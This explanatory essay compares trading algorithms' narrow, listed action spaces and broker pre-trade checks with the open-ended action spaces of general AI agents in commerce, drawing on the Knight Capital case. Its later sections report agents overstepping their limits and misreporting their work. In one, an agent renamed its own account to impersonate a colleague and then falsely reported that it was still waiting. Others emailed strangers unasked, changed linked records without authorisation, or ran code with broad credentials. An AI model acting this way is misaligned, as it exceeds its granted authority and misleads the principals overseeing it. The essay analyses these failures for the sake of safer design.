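# Open-ended action spaces and cross-domain failures in agent commerce

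## How does what a trading algorithm can do differ from what a general agent can do?

Agent commerce is the buying, selling, contracting and paying that AI agents do for people or organisations. A general agent is a language model connected to tools that can carry out many kinds of multi-step task. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) defines AI agents partly as systems that plan and carry out interactions, such as phone calls or online purchases, in open-ended environments. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, who may give it little more than a goal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of telling an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The principal in this example has not chosen the goods or the suppliers.

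Trading algorithms already buy and sell securities for principals, deciding when to trade and sending the orders themselves. Exchanges and brokers have long experience containing their mistakes. How much of that experience applies to general agents depends on the action space of each kind of program, meaning the set of actions it can take given its tools and permissions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes the action space from autonomy, which is how far a system can go without human direction. A high-speed trading program is about as autonomous as software gets, since no human approves its individual orders, but its action space is tiny.

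### Eight messages to an exchange

Nasdaq, the US exchange operator, runs a fast, minimal order connection called OUCH. The *OUCH 5.0 Order Entry Specification* (2023) defines eight types of message that a client program can send.

| Message | Effect | Main bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Enter order | Places an order to buy or sell one stock | 1 to 999,999 shares; price up to $199,999.99; other choices come from short code lists |
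| Replace order | Swaps a live order for a new one | A whole chain of replacements cannot trade more than 999,999 shares |
| Modify order | Changes the type of sale or cuts the size, usually keeping the order's place in the queue | No increase in size; only a few changes of sale type |
| Cancel order | Shrinks or removes an order | A new size, with zero removing whatever remains |
| Mass cancel | Withdraws a firm's waiting orders on an account | All of them, or those that match a stock, side or group |
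| Disable order entry | Blocks a firm's new orders on an account | Needs only a reference number and the firm's code |
| Enable order entry | Lifts the block | The same |
| Account query | Requests the next free reference number | Changes no order |

A new order takes 47 bytes plus optional settings. The client fills in a reference number, a share count, a stock symbol and a price, then picks from lists of codes, including four for the side of the trade, five for how long the order lasts and three for how it appears to other traders. The coded fields allow at most 3,840 combinations. None of the eighteen optional settings, such as a minimum quantity or an expiry time, lets the client ask for anything other than a trade. The closest thing to free text is a 14-character label that identifies the order for the customer.

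One of the eight messages, Disable Order Entry, blocks new orders, and Mass Cancel withdraws those still waiting. A firm that notices its algorithm misbehaving can use these two messages to stop it from trading on that account, but they don't undo purchases already made.

The format also makes it safe to resend an order. Every new order carries a reference number higher than the last, and the exchange ignores any number it has already processed. A client that loses its connection and cannot tell whether an order arrived can send it again. Some payment systems offer similar protection. Email does not, so a supplier who receives the same purchase order twice may well ship twice.

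The order format limits the kind of harm a trading algorithm can do, but not the amount. The largest order that fits the format would be worth about $200 billion, and Knight Capital, a US broker, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 just by sending orders. Whatever goes wrong inside the algorithm, the result is shares bought or sold on one account, plus any effect those trades have on prices.

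That holds however the algorithm makes its decisions. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, emphasizes a different contrast, between payment systems, which follow fixed rules, and language models, which sample their output from a probability distribution and can answer the same prompt in different ways. Inconsistent decisions are a problem for anyone who has to audit a payment. But a program behind an OUCH connection can only trade, however inconsistent it is, whereas one with a company's email and bank login can do much more, even if it is perfectly consistent.

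### A purchasing agent beside it

Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent the job of buying packaging. The agent has an email account, a web browser, a company card, an account with an electronic signing service, and write access to the repository that holds the firm's reordering software. Products of this general type are on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents for teams that prepare reports, write code and respond to messages, within permissions that the organisation sets.

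What the agent can do depends on both its tools and its credentials. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system. With only a browser, the agent can look at a supplier's public prices. If it also has the login for the firm's account there, it can place orders.

Paying an invoice and signing a contract are different action types because each has its own effects and checks. They also fall in different domains, which are groups of systems with their own records, rules and people in charge. The finance department and the card issuer are responsible for card payments, and they keep a ledger and have a procedure for disputes. Lawyers are responsible for contracts, and engineers for the reordering software, where they review changes and run automatic tests. An OUCH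 client works in one domain, while the purchasing agent works in at least three, not counting any its emails affect at other firms.

A general agent's actions also have a less fixed form than a trading algorithm's. A share order has a quantity field with an upper limit. A supply contract has a quantity too, but it also has a duration, penalties for leaving early and perhaps a promise to buy from nobody else, and the agent can sign whatever wording the supplier uploads. An email can contain a promise of any size, which may or may not bind the firm. A change to the reordering software has no amount, but it alters what a second program will buy next month, after the agent has finished its task.

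The agent might misread a price per pallet as a price per box. On an exchange, a mistake like this produces an order of the wrong size. Here it may affect a deposit, a twelve-month commitment and a new threshold in the code, and a clerk who notices the odd deposit has no particular reason to check the repository. No single message can stop all of this agent's activity the way Disable Order Entry stops a trading program from placing orders. The card issuer can freeze the card but not the signing account.

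### Who drew the comparison with trading

Jonathan Zittrain, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard Law School, made the comparison early, in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", an essay in *The Atlantic* in July 2024. He cited the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as a sign that algorithms could already cause wide and rapid disruption. He explained his reasoning at more length that October in a podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024).

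He argued there that the flash crash happened within a limited domain. Traders had set up if-then rules to run on their own, and tended to write them as if nobody else was changing theirs. In his other, smaller example, two Amazon booksellers seem to have priced the same used book by formula, one at about 99% of its rival's price and the other at about 30% above its rival's, which drove the price to roughly $2.4 million. If so, the formulas could only set prices, so the result was an absurd listing that any sensible buyer would ignore.

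Zittrain saw agents as different because users give them a goal and leave them to work out the steps, and because developers had begun connecting language models to outside services, where a model's output could trigger a pizza order or a trade. He was uneasy about agents that act at the borders between firms and marketplaces, where "nobody is asked to internalize the risk, and maybe nobody does".

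Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a flash crash that could happen beyond the financial system, in which millions or billions of agents each do exactly what they should but the combination goes wrong. That differs from the pallet-and-box slip, which needs only one agent and one mistake. Trading has precedents for both, the flash crash for the first and Knight Capital for the second, and they are easy to confuse. Evidence that agents interact badly in large numbers would not show that one agent's error crosses from payments into contracts, or the reverse.

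### Is the action space really unbounded?

Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* describes any action that text can capture, from playing a video game to running a social media account, as potentially within the scope of an agent built on a language model. The qualifier matters because an agent can act only through the tools and credentials it has. Stein gives the example of Google Drive, the file storage service. ChatGPT can open a user's files there only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, supplies a browser and the Google login, or supplies a tool for running code and an access token. The principal therefore sets the limits of the agent's action space, at least initially.

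The limits of what a general agent can do are hard to find. Nasdaq wrote the list of OUCH messages and anyone can read it, but nobody can list all the uses of a web browser in advance. For an agent with a browser, the list would consist of everything that each signed-in website lets its users do, and the websites' owners can add to it without telling the principal. A command line raises the same problem with files and programs. The Drive example also has three routes to the same files, so a principal who removes the Drive tool but leaves the browser signed in makes the files less convenient to reach but barely limits what the agent can do with them.

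Credentials also tend to be coarse. In *gpt agent is standing by*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who had looked into hiring a human assistant, remarks that few existing structures support intermediate permissions, so the assistant either can act fully on your behalf, and could defraud you, or can do nothing useful. The same post describes a tester of ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, who still seemed to be logged in to LinkedIn almost an hour later and could easily get into Google Calendar from a new tab.

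The range of actions available to a general agent can also grow while it works. An agent with an inbox and a card could open an account at a shop that the principal has never used, confirm it by email, and so hold a credential that nobody gave it. Websites can resist this with services such as Cloudflare, which screens web traffic and lets its customers block agents from sensitive pages such as sign-up and login. An agent that can run code can also write itself new tools, but without a new credential, these mostly provide a quicker way into systems that the agent could already enter.

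A general agent's action space is better described as "open-ended" than "unbounded", because it differs from a trading program's in whether someone could list the kinds of effect beforehand. Both allow endless sequences of actions, since an OUCH client can also keep sending varied orders all day. Nasdaq has already listed the kinds of effect the trading program can have. A careful administrator could do the same for an agent with only narrow tools, such as one tool that reads a price list and another that pays a fixed supplier, but could not realistically do so for an agent with a signed-in browser.

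Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a human intervenes. Such a cap limits how long a mistake can continue, but not what a single step can affect. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh thought it unclear how reliably users would be able to control what an agent can and cannot do as instructions grew more general.

### What tools agents have: a count of 177,436

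Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has made the largest public count of tools available to agents. It covers tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside systems. Developers package one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server. Stein searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for repositories that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, added entries from a registry named Smithery, and checked the result against two well-known lists of servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed documentation and unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers from 73,338 candidates. These servers held 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

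The same model sorted the tools by direct impact and by generality. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. A tool that only sends cryptocurrency is narrow, while one that controls a browser or runs arbitrary code is general-purpose. Human experts labelled samples of 100 items each to check the model. Stein measured use roughly by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software.

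| Measure | Start | End | Human agreement with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% | 81% (kappa 0.7) |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% | 72% (kappa 0.3) |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 | 1,578 | 83% (kappa 0.42) |

The two shares cover November 2024 to February 2026, and the payment count starts in January 2025. Kappa measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement.

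The rise in action tools is the best supported of the three results. It is large, the experts mostly agreed with the labels, and the rise was even steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Tools for controlling browsers and whole computers drove the rise. Stein also found that 94% of downloads of general-purpose tools, which have the vaguest limits, were of tools that can change things, while 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow. Stein reads this as a sign that consequential actions are happening in browsers and on desktops, the least controlled settings, when they might have gone through restricted interfaces.

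The general-purpose result deserves less weight because the change is modest, at nine percentage points, and depends on a label about which the experts and the model agreed only fairly well. Random mislabelling would more often hide a trend than create one, but a wrong label on a single very popular server could shift the total. The result gets some support from the fact that general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of everything published while their share of downloads rose, so the change comes from what people chose to install.

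The number of servers able to make payments grew about 34-fold in thirteen months, which seems roughly in line with the growth of public tools overall, from about 4,888 to 177,000, a factor of 36. The comparison is rough because servers and tools are different units. Even so, agents now have well over a thousand ready-made ways to move money, up from a few dozen. Stein also noticed a trend among them towards cryptocurrency, which offers fewer ways to reverse a payment.

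All of these figures share a weakness, because a download records that someone installed a server, but an agent may never have called it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and credited each download to every tool on the server. The data also exclude companies' private tools and the ready-made connectors that people switch on within a chatbot. Stein grants that the data may mostly show what developers were trying out. The starting point is also a problem, since MCP was released in November 2024 and very few people were downloading anything that month.

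The evidence on commerce is thin. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and about 90% of downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools and roughly 5% of downloads. The study is therefore good evidence that agents have gained the means to act widely, but it provides much less evidence about how often people let them buy things.

Stein's data on who writes tools bear on whether agents can extend their own action space. Among newly published servers, the share with visible signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This falls short of agents equipping themselves, since a developer who has a coding agent draft a server may still decide what it does and whether to publish it. But the supply of tools no longer depends on how fast people can write them. Stein notes that counting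 public tools will stop being useful if agents start building what they need on the spot.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

People who would never install an MCP server can now subscribe to a similar bundle. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, on September 29, 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that a Dot can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, adds web browsing, email and purchases, depending on which accounts the user gives it access to.

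Casey Newton, the journalist behind the newsletter Platformer, tried one of OpenAI's Dots at launch. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that his Dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. To help with an insurance broker's form, it also found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. This was a limited test by one journalist who liked the product. But for the insurance form alone, the agent used property, municipal and financial records, and nobody had to design a connection between them.

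On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists tasks such as catching an increase in an internet bill, starting a refund request once the user approves, and helping to build a small business's website and then looking for sales leads. Meta's competing product, Muse, is free and aimed at consumers. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, which makes sense only if people buy through it.

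In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe still described the use of agents in payments as early and limited. OpenAI released its payment feature that November. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that agents can pay without access to the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This process is nearly as constrained as an OUCH order, with a few defined fields and a check on each one.

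Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the December release also let Dots sign in to websites through a password manager. The user approves the login once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password, but the Dot still has access to the account. OpenAI lists action review and approvals among the controls on Dots, so the user may still have a say after the login. However, a purchase through Wallet has its own approval, whereas an approved login opens a whole session, and what the Dot can do in that session depends on the website. Steele reports that OpenAI plans to eventually give the agents more control over purchases.

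## Why do limits on orders contain a trading error, and when do they fail?

The OUCH format does little to limit the size of a mistake. In the United States, brokers are mainly responsible for limiting it. Only registered brokers can be members of a stock exchange, and everyone else has to trade through a broker. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which requires brokers to run pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market.

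Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks. The SEC (2010) calculated that if an algorithm with this "naked" access malfunctioned and sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that effective checks had to be automatic and run before the trade.

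### What the broker must check

The broker sets a maximum exposure in advance for each customer, called a credit threshold, and another for its own trading, called a capital threshold. Its system must reject any order that would push exposure over the relevant threshold. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether judged one at a time or over a short period. Other checks block orders from unauthorised people and orders that would break a trading rule, such as a halt in a particular stock.

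The rule lets brokers set their own thresholds. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. The broker can use an exchange's or vendor's software for the checks, but it must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. The checks cover all orders, whether they come from a person or a program.

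The broker also has to count orders when they are entered. One commenter asked the SEC to let brokers count only completed trades and block further orders once a customer was over the limit. The SEC refused because exposure builds up too fast. It did allow brokers to discount unfilled orders if a reasonable model shows that only some of them are likely to trade.

### One order, five checks

Suppose a customer has a credit threshold of $1 million and can trade on five exchanges. A simple way to enforce the threshold, described in the SEC's release, is to allow $200,000 at each exchange and never let the customer use one exchange's unused credit at another. The customer's program already has $130,000 of unfilled buy orders at one exchange. It now sends an order there for 5,000 shares at $20, while the stock trades at $19.95. The settings below for price, size and duplicate orders are invented,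 since each broker chooses its own.

| Check | Broker's setting | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Approved account, unrestricted stock, no trading halt | Meets all three | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the current price | About 0.25% away | Pass |
| Size | At most 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Pass |
| Duplicates | At most three identical orders a second | First of its kind | Pass |
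| Credit | At most $200,000 at this exchange | $130,000 + $100,000 = $230,000 | Reject |

The broker's system rejects the order even though it looks normal and the customer may have $800,000 of unused credit at the other four exchanges. If the broker had good evidence that only half of this customer's waiting orders trade, it could count the $130,000 as $65,000. The total would then be $165,000 and the order would pass.

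The checks catch different mistakes. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the credit check treats them identically, but the price check rejects the second one. The runaway algorithm's orders, each for 300 shares at $20, would all pass a price or size check, but the credit check would eventually block them. If the running total started at zero, the credit check would let through 33 of these $6,000 orders at each exchange, or 165 in total, worth $990,000. At 1,000 orders a second, the algorithm would reach that limit in less than a fifth of a second.

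### Four features of order controls

These checks are simple, and they work because of four features of trading that other kinds of action may lack.

A broker can list in advance every action a trading program can take on an exchange. The OUCH messages are one such list. The SEC's staff define an order to include any firm offer to buy or sell a security, even the quotes that market makers update all day. The program can acquire shares on the exchange only through a listed action.

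Every order also has a value in money. The broker multiplies price by quantity and adds up the results, so one limit can cover bank shares and oil shares on five exchanges. A signed contract or a code change has no such obvious value.

Even within trading, this second feature does not always hold. The buyer of a share can lose only what it cost, but someone who sells borrowed shares can lose more if the price rises. The problem is worse with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trader who sells one option and buys a second as protection, and who can lose at most $400 per contract. Without the second option, the trader could lose $9,900. A limit based on the face value of the order would not distinguish between the two cases.

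Every order has to pass a broker's checks. Exchanges admit only brokers, but some private trading venues also admitted investors directly, and the SEC's draft rule would have left those investors' orders unchecked. After commenters pointed this out, the SEC made the broker that runs the venue responsible for checking those orders.

Finally, the broker can stop order entry at that gate without first finding the bug or getting the customer's cooperation. Rejecting an order can cost the customer money, for instance if they were trying to sell a falling stock, but it doesn't leave a half-finished transaction to clean up.

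### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

About a year after the rule began to apply, Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to 2003.

Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and never retested Power Peg. After that, if anyone reactivated the function, it would send child orders indefinitely.

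In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. After the open, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

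In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. The SEC (2013) also put the number of orders sent at more than 4 million when it announced the settlement, but its formal findings mention only "millions." Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

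At the open, senior staff saw the positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market, so they tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

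### What the order checks missed at Knight

Most of Knight's order checks came before the router, where the 212 customer orders were valid. Knight also capped order prices at 9.5% from the best quote, but the cap didn't apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, which included these 212. A cap on order size would probably have caught very little, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The useful checks would have been cumulative, such as a firm-wide capital threshold or a comparison between the orders entering the router and those leaving it. The SEC found that Knight had neither in a form that could block orders.

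A system that can take only a few kinds of action can still lose a lot of money. Knight's router could do little except send orders, and it lost about $10 million for every minute it ran. The original mistake was in software deployment, a separate domain from trading with its own checks, so Knight was already a case of cross-domain failure, in which an error in one domain causes harm in another. The SEC said that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for fixing earlier problems too narrowly. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one desk kept using test data when the market reopened, and Knight changed that desk's system without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

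But a working limit would have contained the loss whatever the cause. A capital threshold only requires adding up the orders, so it can stop them even when nobody knows that a technician missed a server. Knight's case is therefore better evidence for enforcing limits than against having them.

The damage was also easy to measure, and nobody had to search contracts, inboxes or code to find out what the router had done. Knight held listed shares with public prices, so it could sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, and its loss was the cost of doing so. Some of the harm did reach other people, because in 75 of the stocks Knight made up more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%, which gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. Knight also broke the rules on short selling, and the loss left it with serious capital problems.

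### Gaps that remain in order controls

In a later case, the checks worked only partly. The FCA, a UK financial regulator, reported that on May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but accidentally created one worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares that it shouldn't have.

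The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains how so much of the order got through. The trader received 711 alerts in a single pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override without reading them all. Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the entire order. Knight also lacked a check on the total.

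FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, publishes the problems its examiners find. In 2026, its *Market Access Rule* still lists brokers that set limits that are unreasonable for their business or that they cannot justify. Some raise a limit during the day without proper approval, or have no process to ensure it is lowered again. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks, or rely on a vendor's tool without understanding how it works.

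A large broker may connect to many exchanges through separate control systems rather than a single gate. FINRA found firms that failed to consider these systems together, for example by not assessing one customer's excessive messages across several connections. Each system can then work as intended while the customer's total goes unchecked. FINRA doesn't say how many firms have each problem, so its findings don't show how well the rule works overall. But the 2022 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule* already listed several of the same problems, including unreasonable thresholds and reliance on vendors, so they aren't just the result of firms adjusting to a new rule.

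### Trading agents built on language models

Knight's router followed fixed instructions, whereas a language model makes the trading decisions in the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined. They rated each published design on nine measures to see whether it included the kinds of control that conventional trading already has. Four measures concerned its behaviour in a market crash, such as how fast it could react and whether it could limit its losses, and five concerned its security against manipulation.

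No design earned full marks on any of the four crash measures, and 39 of the 60 ratings were zero. No paper described an emergency halt that works without waiting for the language model. That wait can be long: TradingAgents, the most popular design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest setup. Wang and Saxena also audited the seven designs with released code and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's released code lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss described in its paper.

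These results are less alarming than they appear, because a zero means only that the paper doesn't describe the control, and none of the seven releases can send an order. They are research prototypes that somebody would have to connect to a brokerage account, and on a US exchange the broker's checks would then apply. Wang and Saxena argue that the designs don't meet the standard already set for conventional algorithms. That criticism is fair under the European Union's rules, which require algorithmic traders themselves to have pre-trade controls and a kill function, but less fair under Rule 15c3-5, which puts the duty on the broker.

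A broker's checks might still miss the problem if many small accounts make the same mistake at once. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market for one stock, where each agent managed 300 shares worth $30,000 and followed decisions they had recorded from real language models. With 400 agents, one fake headline about a regulatory investigation pushed the price down by about 9.6%, although each agent placed only an ordinary sell order. They then added controls outside the model:

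| Control | Average deepest fall after the fake headline |
|---|---|
| None | About 9.6% |
| Stop any agent that loses 3% of its position | 3.6% |
| Freeze new orders automatically after a sharp price fall | 1.1% |
| Act on a headline only if a second source confirms it | 0.1% |

When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% loss limit with a stop-loss that sold the position, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits. Blocking orders is a safer default than automatically placing new ones. But the automatic freeze also halted agents when the market was calm, between 0.6 and 2.4 times in an average hour with the two models that traded on price changes.

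The simulation probably overstates how easily a crash would start, because its agents all made decisions on a four-minute cycle. With that cycle, 400 agents caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in every run. When the cycles varied between one and ten minutes, the same number of agents caused a crash in 13% of runs.

The code audit also found a problem that may matter more for general agents. Two of the seven releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run code written by the language model directly on the operator's computer, without a sandbox. The model also reads news and social media, so a malicious headline could cause a program to run on that machine. No broker would catch this, because no order is involved. Such a system has a much wider action space than an OUCH client, even if its developer thinks of it as a trading agent.

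Wang and Saxena also compare agents in seven fields, including trading, payments, software engineering and law. One point of comparison is how much safety depends on the model behaving well. They rate this dependence low for payments and commerce, where transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply whether the payer is a person or an agent. They rate it high for software engineering because, in their judgment, current agent designs often leave safety to the model, even though engineers have outside controls such as sandboxes, code review and narrowly limited credentials. These ratings are their own reading of the literature, and they did not test agents in the other fields.

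The packaging agent from earlier works in both fields. If it pays a deposit ten times too large, the card issuer may well decline the payment. If it puts the same error into the reordering software, the issuer has no payment to check until the software starts buying.

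## How does one agent's error spread into unrelated systems?

The packaging agent has access to payments, contracts and code, so it can make the same mistake in all three. For a mistake to spread from one to another, something must also carry it. Five mechanisms can do this, each only under a particular condition, and none needs an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), about an open-source AI assistant, points out that a text-only system that misunderstands a request returns a poor answer. An agent with the same misunderstanding may delete data, send messages or start workflows with its user's privileges.

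### A credential that opens more than one system

A login that a firm gives an agent for one job may also work in a second system, or on other records in the same system. If the agent misjudges what its task includes, it may act there too. This can happen only if the login has wider permissions than the job requires and the system checks that the login is valid but not what it is being used for.

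Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a "nearly true" case from about eleven years earlier. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, could run a compiler, which translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy's team had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

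Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. Customers had good reasons to choose where their output went, even in someone else's directory. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler for each new one. "When the code was written to produce the output it was correct!" he wrote. The code became wrong when his team added the permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a particular file.

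The team first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not hand over a capability for them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from systems that look up permissions in a list.

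*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource that it has permission to use but the person who set the task does not. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks them up because it has access for administrative work. The task can also come from another agent. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that lacks a permission and asks for help from one that has it. They consider language models especially prone to comply, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

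Giving an agent fewer tools may not help much if its credential stays the same. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. In its error analysis for one of them, ServiceNow, 97.3% of the command-line agents' tool calls used curl, a program that sends web requests. An agent allowed only curl could still reach the whole platform, and if curl were banned, it would write a short script instead. The paper concludes that limits should be set on the credential.

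Agents sometimes change linked records when the task doesn't require it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage that also has an internal ticket. A model that also comments on the ticket has exceeded its instructions. The models made unauthorised changes in 21.0% of runs when there were related records in several tools, compared with 9.4% when the target had no related records.

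In that comparison, linked records seem to matter mainly when the agent has to guess what its user means. About a quarter of the tasks with linked tools were deliberately ambiguous, such as a request that could refer to either of two emails. The models acted on these without asking 62.2% of the time. Without the ambiguous tasks, the published rates work out to about 7% with linked tools and 9% with an isolated target. The benchmark counts any change beyond the user's permission, even a harmless one.

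### An obstacle and a different kind of action

When an exchange rejects a trading program's order, the program can do little except send another order, but a general agent may switch to another type of action. If the system refuses an action or returns an error, the model receives the error message and proposes something else. Reid and colleagues treat this loop as what distinguishes an agent from a simpler use of a language model, because it lets the system try different strategies. The error spreads if the next strategy belongs to another domain, which can happen only if the agent has a credential for that domain and no rule makes it stop and ask after a failure.

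*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman et al., 2026) tested agents in an environment that produced ordinary errors. One agent was asked to fetch and analyse a data file from a public website, which kept returning a "too many requests" error. The agent tried reloading the page, guessing at other directories, using an internet archive and using a third-party service that displays web pages as text. Through that service it found the site owner's résumé, which included an email address. Still without the file, the agent used a simulated mail tool to send the owner an unsolicited email asking for it.

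*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find some code. Instead of searching the staff directory for Turner, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Nobody restored the account's name. Difficulty finding Turner led to the change, but the agent could alter a staff record only because its login gave it administrator rights.

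In the ServiceNow tests, some agents had only a fixed catalogue of tools, and on 12 tasks no tool exposed the data they needed. The agents instead created a small program on the platform's server and ran it with the credential's privileges. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* notes that this is harder to audit than the direct request the catalogue had ruled out.

An agent could stop instead, but *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that training and testing both favour agents that carry on. One of its examples is a widely used test that compares the final state of a database with the correct answer. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it. An agent that pauses to ask may run out of turns and score nothing.

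### A false record that other software reads

An agent can also cause harm in systems it never enters. If it writes a wrong value to a shared record in the correct format, the system accepts the value and a second program acts on it. Anyone who inspects the second program will find that it worked as designed. This can happen only when other software depends on the record and has no independent source to check it against.

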